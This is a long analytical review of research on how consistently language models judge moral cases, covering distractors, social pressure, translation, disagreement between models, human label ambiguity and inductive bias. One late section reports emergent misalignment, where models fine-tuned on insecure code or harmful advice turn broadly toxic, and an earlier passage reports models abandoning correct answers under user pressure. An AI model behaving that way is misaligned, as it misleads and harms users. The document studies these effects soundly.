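In psychology experiments, bad smells and loud noises have influenced people's moral behaviour. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested for a similar effect in language models by adding short, irrelevant passages to moral cases, such as descriptions of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. Unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the rule-following action by more than 30 percentage points on average, even in clear-cut cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

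Llama-3.2-3B is a small model. Pleasant and neutral passages also lowered the probability, so part of the drop came from adding any text to the prompt. The passages had no significant effect on GPT-4.1's verdicts about everyday acts from Delphi's Norm Bank or about Reddit dilemmas.

Social pressure is harder to classify as irrelevant. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models factual and moral questions, then repeated them with a remark that experts or most people favoured one of the answers, collecting 972,000 responses under pressure. With the strongest remarks, models switched from a wrong factual answer to the right one 40.2% of the time and from right to wrong 31.8% of the time. On moral questions from ETHICS, they switched toward the dataset's label 36.8% of the time and away from it 37.1% of the time. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models can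 tell good pressure from bad on factual questions but not on moral ones.

The moral half of this conclusion is doubtful. Before any pressure, the models matched 50.3% of the moral labels on average, and guessing would match 50%. If their first answers were almost unrelated to the labels, there is little reason to expect them to change their answers less often under pressure away from the labels than under pressure toward them. A moral judgment predictor might also be right to change its answer, because a remark about what most people think is evidence about the verdict it is meant to predict.

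Under misleading pressure, GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68.2% of its moral answers that had matched the labels, compared with 13.1% for GPT-4o and 10.4% for Llama-3.1-70B. Two models could therefore agree on a case without pressure and disagree once a user pushed back.

Translating a case is a larger change than rewording it. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 models in six languages. On a dataset with labels collected separately from speakers of each language, the models' scores were:

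| Language | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's verdicts of a given kind that are correct with the share of cases of that kind that it finds. It measures how well a model's verdicts match the human labels, and both the verdicts and the labels could differ between languages. These figures therefore do not show how often a model changed its verdict from one language to another.

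The models' explanations varied less than their scores. Farid and colleagues had another model classify the explanations of Qwen3.5-27B, their best performer, and found that weighing consequences was the most common approach in every language except Hindi, where appeals to duty were more common. The model may be applying much the same principles in every language but understanding the cases less well in some, in which case its Hindi verdicts would reflect its grasp of Hindi more than its moral principles.

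### Disagreement between models

In the 2025 study, Sachdeva and van Nuenen found much less agreement between models than within them. Alpha was 0.31 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the same company made both. GPT-3.5 had an alpha of 0.13 with Claude Haiku and 0.14 with PaLM 2. Llama 2 and Mistral had negative values with every other model.

Those negative values come largely from how the models used the labels. Llama 2 blamed the narrator in most posts, while Mistral blamed both parties or neither in about three quarters of them. A model that blames almost everyone has an unusual threshold for blame or misinterprets the instructions. Either problem can produce low agreement even if the model doesn't differ from others in which acts it treats as worse.

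In one post, a woman with social anxiety asked her sibling to buy her an emergency contraceptive, and the sibling refused. The researchers chose this post because the verdicts were unusually diverse. The seven models gave four different verdicts, but some of their explanations were similar. GPT-4 blamed neither sibling. Claude Haiku chose the label for blaming the woman, yet described her request as reasonable in its explanation. The two verdicts may differ mainly because the models interpreted the label differently.

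The four newer models in the follow-up study agreed more. Any two gave the same verdict on 63.4% to 77.3% of dilemmas, averaging 70.8%. Noise cannot explain all the remaining disagreement. Assuming two verdicts per dilemma, as before, the two noisiest models would together depart from their usual verdicts on at most about 15% of dilemmas, but even the pair that agreed most differed on 22.7%.

Wording could also explain some of the disagreement between models. On average, two models disagreed on 29.2% of dilemmas, and a single model changed its verdict on 24.3% when the story was told from a different viewpoint. Changing the model therefore had only a slightly larger effect than changing the viewpoint. Models may respond differently to the forum's style, so some of their disagreement might shrink or reverse in another version of the story.

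The researchers have the data to check this, since every model judged 12 versions of each dilemma. For any two models, they could set aside the dilemmas on which either model's verdict changed between versions, then count how often the two disagreed on the rest. That count would be a reasonable estimate of the models' stable differences. The researchers could also sort the disputed dilemmas by their moral features. If one model consistently excused harm that the victim had agreed to and the other did not, that would suggest the models apply different rules.

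### Thinking mode and newer models

Madur tested five models available in April 2026: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model judged 100 scenarios as permissible or not, with and without a thinking mode. In thinking mode, the model writes out reasoning before it answers. Agreement was high both without thinking (alpha = 0.78) and with it (alpha = 0.79).

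Rewording a scenario also rarely changed a model's verdict. The test included ten scenarios in two phrasings each, and every model gave the same verdict on both phrasings for at least nine of them. This is encouraging compared with the Reddit results, but ten scenarios is a small sample, and paraphrasing is a milder change than switching the narrator.

The high average depends on the choice of cases. All five models agreed on 79 scenarios, including the standard trolley problem. Madur points out that the models' training text almost certainly included such cases, along with philosophers' usual answers. The models could therefore agree by repeating those answers, even if they had learned different rules for unfamiliar cases.

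The other 21 scenarios included torture to find a ticking bomb, harmless violations of taboos, and the editing of human embryos. Alpha for these was only 0.08 without thinking, which the paper describes as near chance. But Madur put scenarios in this group because the models disagreed on them, which forces alpha down. When one of five models disagrees with the rest, six of the ten possible pairs still agree. Even if all 21 scenarios had split this way, alpha could be no higher than about 0.2. On average, 5.4 pairs agreed, which means that about 15 of the scenarios split four to one and about six split three to two.

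With thinking on, the average for these scenarios rose to 6.7 pairs and alpha rose to 0.23, though the uncertainty interval for the rise in alpha includes zero. Some improvement was likely anyway, because Madur had selected the scenarios for disagreement with thinking off, and any disagreement due to chance would tend to fade in a new round of answers. The same effect would help explain why the models split on four scenarios where they had been unanimous with thinking off.

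Thinking mode changed few verdicts overall. It reversed 1% for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. The average amount of thinking per answer ranged from 33 tokens (words or word fragments) for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen, so Claude's verdicts may have been stable only because it did so little thinking.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of Reddit dilemmas suggests that agreement between models depends more on the case than on the reasoning. They searched the models' written reasoning for signs of rechecking a conclusion or considering another reading. These signs tended to appear on the same dilemmas for every model. The models agreed 24.6% of the time on dilemmas where the signs were most frequent, and 81.7% of the time on dilemmas where there were none.

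### Equal scores on one dataset and unequal scores on another

Accuracy on public datasets offers another way to compare general models. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tested three models on 400 examples from each of several datasets:

| Model | ETHICS | Moral Stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.4% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.4% | 74.8% |
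| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.9% | 49.9% |

Llama and Qwen score about equally well on ETHICS but are 25 points apart on Moral Stories. This gap should not be interpreted in the same way as the one between BERT-base and ALBERT-xxlarge, even though those models showed a similar pattern, scoring close together on the ordinary ETHICS stories and far apart on the hard ones.

Guessing scores 50% on both datasets, and two models that score near that level can give very different answers. With error rates of 41.6% and 40.1%, Llama and Qwen could disagree on 1.5% to 81.7% of the ETHICS examples. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 48%. Llama and Qwen may have little in common beyond their low scores, unlike BERT-base and ALBERT-xxlarge, which had both clearly learned to judge the ordinary stories.

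The ETHICS sample left out the commonsense stories and drew 100 examples from each of the other four parts. In the part on virtue, a model had to decide whether a character trait fitted a description, and the correct answer was "no" 88.3% of the time. Llama scored 24.0% and Qwen 28.3%, because both answered "yes" far too often. This shared tendency, which has little to do with ethics, partly explains why their total scores are similar.

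Qwen's score on Moral Stories is also suspicious. It is no better than chance, which may mean that Qwen had trouble with the format of the task. The task is to pick the better of two actions, and one example contrasts a father who installs cameras to protect his children with one who installs an electric fence that shocks a child. Six OpenAI models, including the small GPT-4o-mini, got all 100 examples right in a pilot test, so a chance-level score is surprising for a model of Qwen's size.

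The pilot test is a better example of equal scores hiding differences between models. The six models that tied at 100% on Moral Stories scored between 67% and 84% on 100 commonsense examples from ETHICS. Some of the lower scores came from hedged answers that the automatic marking could not interpret, and Huang and colleagues attribute most of the rest to clear verdicts that contradicted the label. GPT-4o scored 76% on these examples but 48.6% in Kim and Flanigan's test, which mixed commonsense examples with three other parts of ETHICS and put every item in a two-option format. Its accuracy on ETHICS evidently depends heavily on which examples researchers choose and how they pose them.

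### Different behaviour under the same written principles

Some developers write a document describing how their models should behave and use it in training. OpenAI calls its version a model spec. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* that when models respond differently to the same request, the cause is often a gap or contradiction in such a document. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, then collected responses from twelve models from four companies. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs.

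These are requests for help rather than for moral verdicts, so the researchers needed a different measure of disagreement. Another model scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. For each request, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores across models for each value and used the larger of the two. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

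Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI, which trains its models to follow its published spec. Three models judged by majority vote whether each response complied. On 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, all five OpenAI models broke the spec, and this rose to 5.1% for requests where their responses diverged strongly. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of faults in the spec, since five different responses should usually include an acceptable one. But hard requests could cause both divergence and violations even if the spec were perfect. Pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of responses, which fits with the spec being ambiguous but also makes the count of violations less reliable.

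In 17.9% of the sampled requests where the OpenAI models diverged strongly, all five responses complied with the spec. For example, when a user in danger asked how to build a gun from household items, every model refused, but some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others offered no alternative. These requests are more relevant to underspecification than those where a model broke the spec, because the spec leaves open which response to give, much as labels can leave open which rule a predictor learns. Size, data, training methods and chance could all have influenced which response each model learned. Retraining one of the models with a new random seed would show how much chance contributes.

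## How far the human labels settle the answer

Models may disagree partly because the people who supplied the labels disagreed. If half of all people think it was wrong to give the lethal injection and half do not, two predictors may disagree about the case just as two people picked at random might, and neither has clearly failed.

Human labels can leave a verdict open for three reasons. People who know all the facts may still disagree about the case. The description may omit facts that matter, such as whether a dying man was thinking clearly. The question may also be ambiguous, because "Was this wrong?" could be about morality, the law or how much blame the person who acted deserves.

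### When people disagree about the case

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) contains 32,766 anecdotes from the Reddit forum that supplied the longer ETHICS stories, along with 626,714 judgments by commenters. *Scruples* includes divisive posts, whereas ETHICS kept only those with near-unanimous votes. Its main task is to predict how commenters' verdicts divide among five options: the narrator is to blame, the other party is, everybody is, nobody is, or more information is needed.

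No model can get a perfect score on such data. Suppose 60% of people would blame the narrator, and five people comment. Most of those five will clear the narrator 32% of the time, so even a model that knew the true share would often miss the label. To estimate the best attainable score, Lourie and colleagues imagine an oracle that knows the probability of each verdict but not the votes people actually cast:

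p_i ~ Dirichlet(α)

Y_i ~ Multinomial(p_i, N_i)

Here p_i gives the probability of each verdict on anecdote i, N_i is the number of votes, and Y_i is the number of votes for each verdict. The Dirichlet distribution describes how much anecdotes vary, from nearly unanimous to evenly split. The researchers fit α to the whole dataset, work out which values of p_i are plausible given each anecdote's votes, and average the oracle's score over those values.

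They also built a simpler task from pairs of short acts, such as putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs, in which the model picks the act that people found less ethical. The scores are F1 averaged over the possible answers:

| Task | Best model | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in the wrong in an anecdote | 0.305 | 0.707 |
| Which of two short acts is less ethical | 0.783 | 0.846 |

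Variation in people's votes explains most of the gap between the model's score and a perfect one on the short acts. On the anecdotes, the best model was 0.4 below the ceiling, so human disagreement cannot explain most of its errors. Lourie and colleagues suspect that the models had more trouble following complicated stories than making basic moral judgments. Newer models may do much better than these versions of BERT and RoBERTa, but the ceiling would stay the same because it depends only on the votes.

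A prediction of 50% can mean that people are evenly split, or that nearly everyone agrees but the model cannot predict which verdict they favor. Lourie and colleagues distinguish these cases by having the model output the α values of a Dirichlet distribution for each case it judges. With two verdicts, α = (50, 50) and α = (0.5, 0.5) both average 50%. The first predicts that people disagree, because the share who choose "wrong" is almost certainly between 40% and 60%. Under the second, the share is more likely than not to be below 20% or above 80%, so most people probably agree, but the favored verdict is uncertain.

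Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether ordinary predictors are less certain about contested cases. They used the contested posts they had set aside, where readers' votes were within 10 points of an even split. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model is less certain about a randomly chosen contested post than about a randomly chosen clear-cut one, so guessing would give 50%. BERT-large scored 58%, RoBERTa-large 69% and ALBERT-xxlarge 56%. The training data may partly explain these scores, since every label was a plain "wrong" or "not wrong" and no example had a target near 50%. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) also found that model uncertainty in content moderation does not fully match human uncertainty.

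People in different countries may also disagree. The Indian workers' majority verdicts matched 93.9% of the labels on the short ETHICS stories, but those stories had already passed an agreement filter, so the figure doesn't indicate how much countries differ on mercy killing.

On more divisive topics, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models' scores with two international surveys and found that the models underestimated how much countries differ, especially on sexuality and family. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) reports that the best of 20 models had correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 with survey scores. Both results could hold for the same model, because a model can rank countries correctly while understating the differences between them.

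### Whether models split where people split

Researchers can prompt a general-purpose model many times and compare the spread of its verdicts with the spread among people. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, did this with 1,618 Reddit dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, or about 32 per dilemma. They prompted each of ten models once for every human judgment and calculated:

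gap = |share of people who judge the act acceptable − share of the model's answers that do|

The average gap was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. Models matched people well when at least 90% of people agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the gap for the GPT models rose to about 0.34, which corresponds to giving one verdict about 84% of the time. Russo and colleagues report in an earlier version of the paper that this verdict was usually "acceptable".

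Some of this rise comes from the measure itself, because a model that always gave the majority verdict would have a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. The experiment also has a confound, because people judged the original posts while the models judged versions rewritten by GPT-4o-mini. Readers of the two versions gave similar answers to factual questions about them, but rewriting a story can change a model's verdict even when the facts stay the same.

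Russo and colleagues also pooled the answers of all the models, but this reduced the gap on the most divisive dilemmas only to about 0.30. If ten models each gave one verdict 84% of the time, but each model's favoured verdict were random, their differences would largely cancel and leave a gap of about 0.08. The models therefore seem to have favoured the same side on most of the dilemmas that divided people.

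Models do seem more likely to disagree on cases that divide people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified texts from 14 political science studies and had 13 models do the same. The models disagreed with one another more on texts that had divided the three researchers. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the texts or the coding rules were ambiguous, though difficult texts could also cause both people and models to make mistakes. Madur likewise notes that the moral scenarios that divided the models were mostly ones philosophers already treat as contested, but did not collect human ratings to check. These findings are consistent with the results on Reddit dilemmas, since models can disagree more often on contested cases than on others and still usually agree.

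The answer format can also create disagreement. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, including 100 evenly split anecdotes from Scruples. The models often gave neutral answers when the prompt explicitly allowed them, but took sides much more often when they had to score or compare written arguments for each position. In a preliminary test without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o often picked a side. A test that accepts only "wrong" or "not wrong" could therefore record a disagreement between two models that would both have called the case debatable.

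### When the description leaves out facts

In ETHICS, the "wrong" label for "I broke into a building" holds only in ordinary circumstances, and predictors may differ in what they treat as ordinary. Suppose two predictors have learned that breaking in is wrong except to save a life. One behaves as if 10% of people who break into buildings are saving someone, and the other as if 60% are. The first gives the act a 90% probability of being wrong and the second gives it 40%, so their verdicts conflict even though they learned the same rule.

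ClarifyDelphi, a system that asks for missing facts, gives some idea of how often they matter. Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, trained it in a loop:

1. The system receives a short situation, such as offering someone a cup of coffee, and writes a question about it.
2. Another model invents one answer that supports the usual verdict and one that weakens it.
3. Delphi judges the situation with each answer added, giving probabilities for "bad", "ok" and "good".
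4. The system earns a reward equal to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they move apart.

The question "Who did you offer it to?" gets a high reward because the answer could be a colleague or a toddler, while "When did you offer it?" gets little reward.

For 44% of the system's questions, human assessors could think of one answer that would support their verdict and another that would reverse it. Of the answers that the second model invented, 25% reversed Delphi's verdict. The system had learned to look for the facts most likely to matter, so this result does not show that a quarter of short descriptions are too vague to judge. Delphi also seems to have reacted to some facts that people would ignore. Another method, which chose questions for their effect on Delphi, reversed 33% of its verdicts, but people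 could imagine both kinds of answer for only 35% of those questions.

Longer descriptions help, but they do not guarantee that everyone has the same facts in mind. Scruples anecdotes average about 400 words, and readers asked for more information in only 2.1% of the judgments. They may have had all they needed, or they may have filled the gaps without noticing.

### When the question is ambiguous

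Two labellers can agree about an act and still label it differently because they are answering different questions. In 64 of the 100 dilemmas described in *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), the ethically right action was not the one that would benefit the person described. A labeller who read "What should this person do?" as a request for advice might therefore choose the opposite action from one who read it as a moral question.

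Even questions that seem logically equivalent can produce different labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of workers checked whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Another group saw the rule and judged whether the item broke it. There were 2,000 items for each rule, and each group labeled every item 20 times.

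Labels from workers who checked features indicated more violations than the other group's labels under all four rules. The average difference was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The two groups' labels differed significantly for 37.8% of the meals, and for 63.3% of the meals on which the feature checkers often disagreed. They differed significantly for only 3.5% of the comments. Since up to 5% of items could show a significant difference by chance, this is weak evidence that any particular comment received different labels.

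The difference remained when Balagopalan and colleagues told the feature checkers the purpose of the judgment, such as deciding whether clothes could be worn in an office. They suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a judgment could harm someone.

The choice of question also affected models. Those trained on the feature checkers' labels predicted direct judgments less accurately and flagged too many violations. The loss in accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20% to 40% label noise. Two teams' moral judgment predictors may disagree simply because the teams asked people different questions.

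The effect may not be the same size for moral judgments as for dress codes, but moral datasets are labeled using different questions. The ETHICS commonsense labels record whether the narrator clearly should not have acted as they did, while the Scruples labels record who is in the wrong. A more precise question can reduce disagreement. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague set of coding instructions, people agreed more with one another and with the models.

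### Isolating disagreement that comes from the models

Disagreement between models would be the best evidence about the models themselves when the case is fully described, the question is clear, and people agree on the answer. Retrained toxicity models sometimes disagreed on such cases, and the proposed experiment with 60 retrained models could check whether moral judgment predictors do too.

For each case, researchers could compare how often two random models disagree with how often two random people do. If a share h of people choose "wrong", two random people disagree with probability 2h(1 − h). When 95% of people agree, that probability is 9.5%. If 60 retrained models split evenly on the same case, 51% of pairs disagree, far more than human disagreement could explain.

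The lethal injection is a poor test case because people disagree about mercy killing. A better case would separate the same two rules but be one where people agree. Suppose a healthy man, drunk and heartbroken after a breakup, begs a friend to kill him, and the friend does. Almost everyone would probably call this wrong. A model that had learned that killing a person is wrong would also output "wrong", but a model that had learned only that killing a person who wants to live is wrong would output "not wrong".

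Researchers could prepare several hundred such cases in three steps. First, a pilot group would read each case and list any missing facts that could reverse their verdict, and the researchers would add those facts. Next, the researchers would specify the question, for example by asking whether the act was morally wrong regardless of the law, and drop any case whose verdict changed under a second, equivalent wording. Finally, 40 new labellers would judge each case, and the researchers would keep it only if at least 38 gave the same verdict. A case on which 80% of people agree would pass less than 1% of the time, while one on which 97% agree would pass about 88% of the time.

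The retrained models would then predict verdicts for the remaining cases, each in several wordings. If the models gave different verdicts on a case where people agreed, and each model's verdict stayed the same across wordings, neither disagreement among the labellers nor the phrasing could explain the difference.

The researchers should also count cases where the models agree with one another but disagree with people. Such cases would point to a structural failure. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) made a similar count for a different task, detecting moralising language. In 12 of 150 texts, at least 80% of the models gave one answer and at least 80% of the people gave the opposite answer.

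## What pushes models toward the same rule

Many rules can fit the same labels without many different models resulting, because training may strongly favour one of them.

Bayes' theorem, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses, helps to locate the source of this preference. Let r1 be the rule that killing a person is wrong, r2 the rule that killing a person who wants to live is wrong, and D the labels:

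P(r1 | D) / P(r2 | D) = [P(r1) / P(r2)] × [P(D | r1) / P(D | r2)]

If every victim in the data wanted to live, both rules predict the labels equally well, so the last ratio is 1 and no number of labels changes the odds. Networks do not calculate these odds, but the same limit applies to them. If a network learns r1 instead of r2, the cause must be its inductive bias, which depends on its architecture, its pretraining and the way training adjusts its parameters.

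### A preference for simple rules

The most common explanation for why models learn the same rule is that networks are biased toward simple rules. In an idealised version, each extra bit needed to describe a rule halves its prior probability. A rule five bits shorter than its only alternative would be 32 times as likely, so about 97% of runs would learn it, and two runs would learn different rules only about 6% of the time.

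Real networks may somewhat favour simple rules. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points to some signs of a simplicity bias in modern models, but leaves open whether the bias favours all short programs and how practical training methods affect it. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) calls "simplicity bias" a broad and vague label. It also notes that transformers, the network design behind most language models, have succeeded on so many tasks that their bias must suit much real-world data.

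Simplicity also depends on vocabulary. In English, "killing a person is wrong" is shorter than the rule about people who want to live. In a language with a single word for killing someone who wants to live, the difference could disappear or reverse. Goodman's "grue" raises the same problem, since a speaker who grew up with "grue" would need a longer phrase for "green". A network gets its vocabulary from pretraining. A network that already represents consent can easily use it in a rule, while one that doesn't would have to learn it during fine-tuning. Two pretrained models could therefore favour opposite rules, each consistently across fine-tuning seeds.

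Proving that models prefer simple rules would not show that the preference is good, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues about learning in general. The preference is especially doubtful in ethics, because most people want at least some exceptions for self-defence, consent and emergencies, and these make a rule longer.

The variety of the training data matters too. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes work by Kawata and colleagues on whether a transformer learns to look up information by its content, which works on new kinds of input, or by its position, which does not. Low-diversity data favoured the positional shortcut, with a sharp switch to the general method as diversity increased. A moral dataset that omits contested topics may have less of the variety that helps a network learn a general method instead of a shortcut.

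### Two groups among the BERT models

The 100 fine-tuned BERT models show how strong such a bias can be in practice. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that the models' parameters fall into two groups, even though the models' scores on swapped sentences had seemed to lie along a continuous scale.

They compared models by mixing their parameters. If θ_A and θ_B are the lists of parameters of two models, the mixtures between them are:

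θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

The researchers measured the loss of these mixtures on ordinary held-out sentences. If it stays low all the way from one model to the other, the two lie in the same basin, a region of parameter settings that all work well. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them:

barrier = the largest value over α of L(θ_α) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

Barriers separated models that did well on the swapped sentences from models that did badly, but there were generally no barriers within either set. Juneja and colleagues then grouped the models using a measure based on these barriers, without using the swapped sentences, and a model's group still predicted how well it handled swaps. Models near the boundary between the groups showed intermediate behavior, which helps explain the continuous range of scores.

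Models in the larger group are sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller group treat a sentence more like an unordered set of words. The bias favoured one flawed rule over another, because the larger group's models tend to do worse on a different trap, in which the first sentence contains the second as a complete clause without implying it. For example, "Unless the pilot slept, the plane landed" contains "the pilot slept" but does not imply it.

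Longer training did not move all the runs into the same group. In a similar experiment on recognising paraphrased questions, models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger group, but those near the centre of the smaller group moved further into it. Earlier studies of image classifiers, by contrast, found that separate runs consistently reach the same basin. Juneja and colleagues conclude that runs starting from a pretrained language model may tend towards a small set of basins rather than a single one.

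The two groups process sentences in much the same way until late in the network. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, joined the early layers of one BERT model to the later layers of another. Joining them at an early layer barely reduced accuracy, whichever groups the models came from. When the first model supplied more than about three quarters of the layers, accuracy fell significantly if the models came from different groups but still barely fell if they came from the same group.

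If moral judgment predictors behave similarly, 60 retrained copies might learn only one or two rules about killing. The copies might also share similar representations of harm and consent but weigh them differently in their last layers. Measuring barriers or joining layers would add little work to the proposed retraining experiment, since both need only ordinary cases. A barrier would show that two models had reached different solutions, but the researchers would still need to test cases of mercy killing to learn whether the solutions differ on that subject.

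### A direction for good and bad

Fine-tuning may find much of a moral rule already in place. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for one in a version of BERT that turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and computed the direction along which the resulting vectors varied most. The moral score of any other phrase is its position along this direction:

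score(u) = u · m

where u is the phrase's vector and m is the direction. The researchers scaled the scores so that "kill people" got −1.

Nobody had trained the model on moral labels, but its scores correlated at 0.78 with the answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people recruited online. Its scores also varied with context, with "killing" at −0.9 and "killing time" at 0.4. On 966 pairs from the ETHICS commonsense test, it picked the more acceptable story 84.16% of the time. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network would all start with this information, which would make their verdicts more alike.

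The direction depended partly on the researchers' choice of verbs, which earlier work had identified as clearly positive, clearly negative or in between. With randomly selected verbs, the main direction correlated moderately or not at all with human answers. Another sentence encoder had no single clear direction, so the result may not apply to every language model.

A common direction is also compatible with different rules. Theft scores low and greeting a friend scores high under both the harm rule and the consent rule, so either rule could produce such a scale. A correlation of 0.79 means the scores account for about 62% of the variation in people's answers. The remaining 38% could easily include cases on which the two rules differ.

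The scores also include errors that retrained models might share. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, almost as low as "eating humans" at −0.7, although the students were evenly divided about eating meat and about 90% of the people online approved of it. If ten predictors built on this network all rated eating meat as wrong, their agreement would be evidence of what they inherited from pretraining, not that people condemn it.

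### Narrow training with broad effects

If models have a general representation of good and bad, training them on one kind of wrongdoing might change their conduct elsewhere. Researchers have found such an effect, which they call emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws. The models then gave toxic answers to general questions. Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The educational comparison is more informative because it suggests that the models responded to something like the code's purpose, not just its flaws.

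At least two rules fit the training answers, one to write insecure code and the other to behave badly in general. Nothing in the data favours the broad rule, but models learn it more easily, according to work by Soligo and colleagues. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work and also reports training a model on risky financial advice while varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. The team looked for a run that learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. Inductive bias thus seems to resolve the ambiguity in much the same way each time, towards the broad rule, which a developer who wanted only a change in coding style would regret.

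One explanation, proposed in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), is that models learn to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them. Switching to a malicious character might then be easier than learning one isolated bad habit. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. The researchers compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found several features associated with misaligned characters. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest control over the broad change in behavior.

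Different harmful datasets can also affect the same parts of a network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, which move information between words, by how much each head contributed to the misaligned direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number of shared heads would be about 0.001.

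Restoring the original output of each copy's top five heads reduced the share of misaligned answers:

| Training data | Before | After restoring five heads |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% |

The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. All three copies also came from one model, so the shared heads are evidence of the effect of a common starting point and do not show that separately pretrained models would use similar components.

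The change is less general than the term "evil character" suggests. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the closer a prompt was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be (average correlation −0.73 between distance and harmfulness). Rewriting the training data in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

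They also compared the misaligned directions that different datasets produced in the model Olmo. The medical and financial directions had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, while the medical and insecure-code directions had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the medically trained model reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.28%. These results would not occur if the model had a single internal scale of good and bad.

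Superficial features of the data can look like moral ones. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behaviour and protect the model from the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

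*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports another objection from Minder and colleagues, who consider training on narrow data an unrealistic stand-in for full training and recommend mixing in harmless examples. These experiments are also indirect evidence about moral judgment, because they measure how a model acts, and a model that acts like a villain might still classify villainous acts correctly.

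### Whether larger models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become larger and more capable, their internal representations grow more alike. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* lists their paper among those that use a simplicity bias to explain the behaviour of practical networks. If this holds for moral matters, some of the divergence among small models like BERT might disappear as models grow.

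Brown and colleagues' study provides a limited test. They compared the representations of Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same text. Early layers were very similar across sizes. The middle layers of the 1-billion and 1.4-billion-parameter models also substantially resembled those of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But the middle layers of the 2.8-billion-parameter model were unlike those of every other model with at least a billion parameters. Its design departs from the family's usual scaling in some respects, so architecture may matter as much as size.

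Similar representations would not guarantee similar verdicts. The ten reward models that shared one frozen language model had identical representations up to their final layer, but their scores varied substantially. Two predictors could likewise both represent that a dying man is in pain and has begged for an injection, yet weight his request differently.

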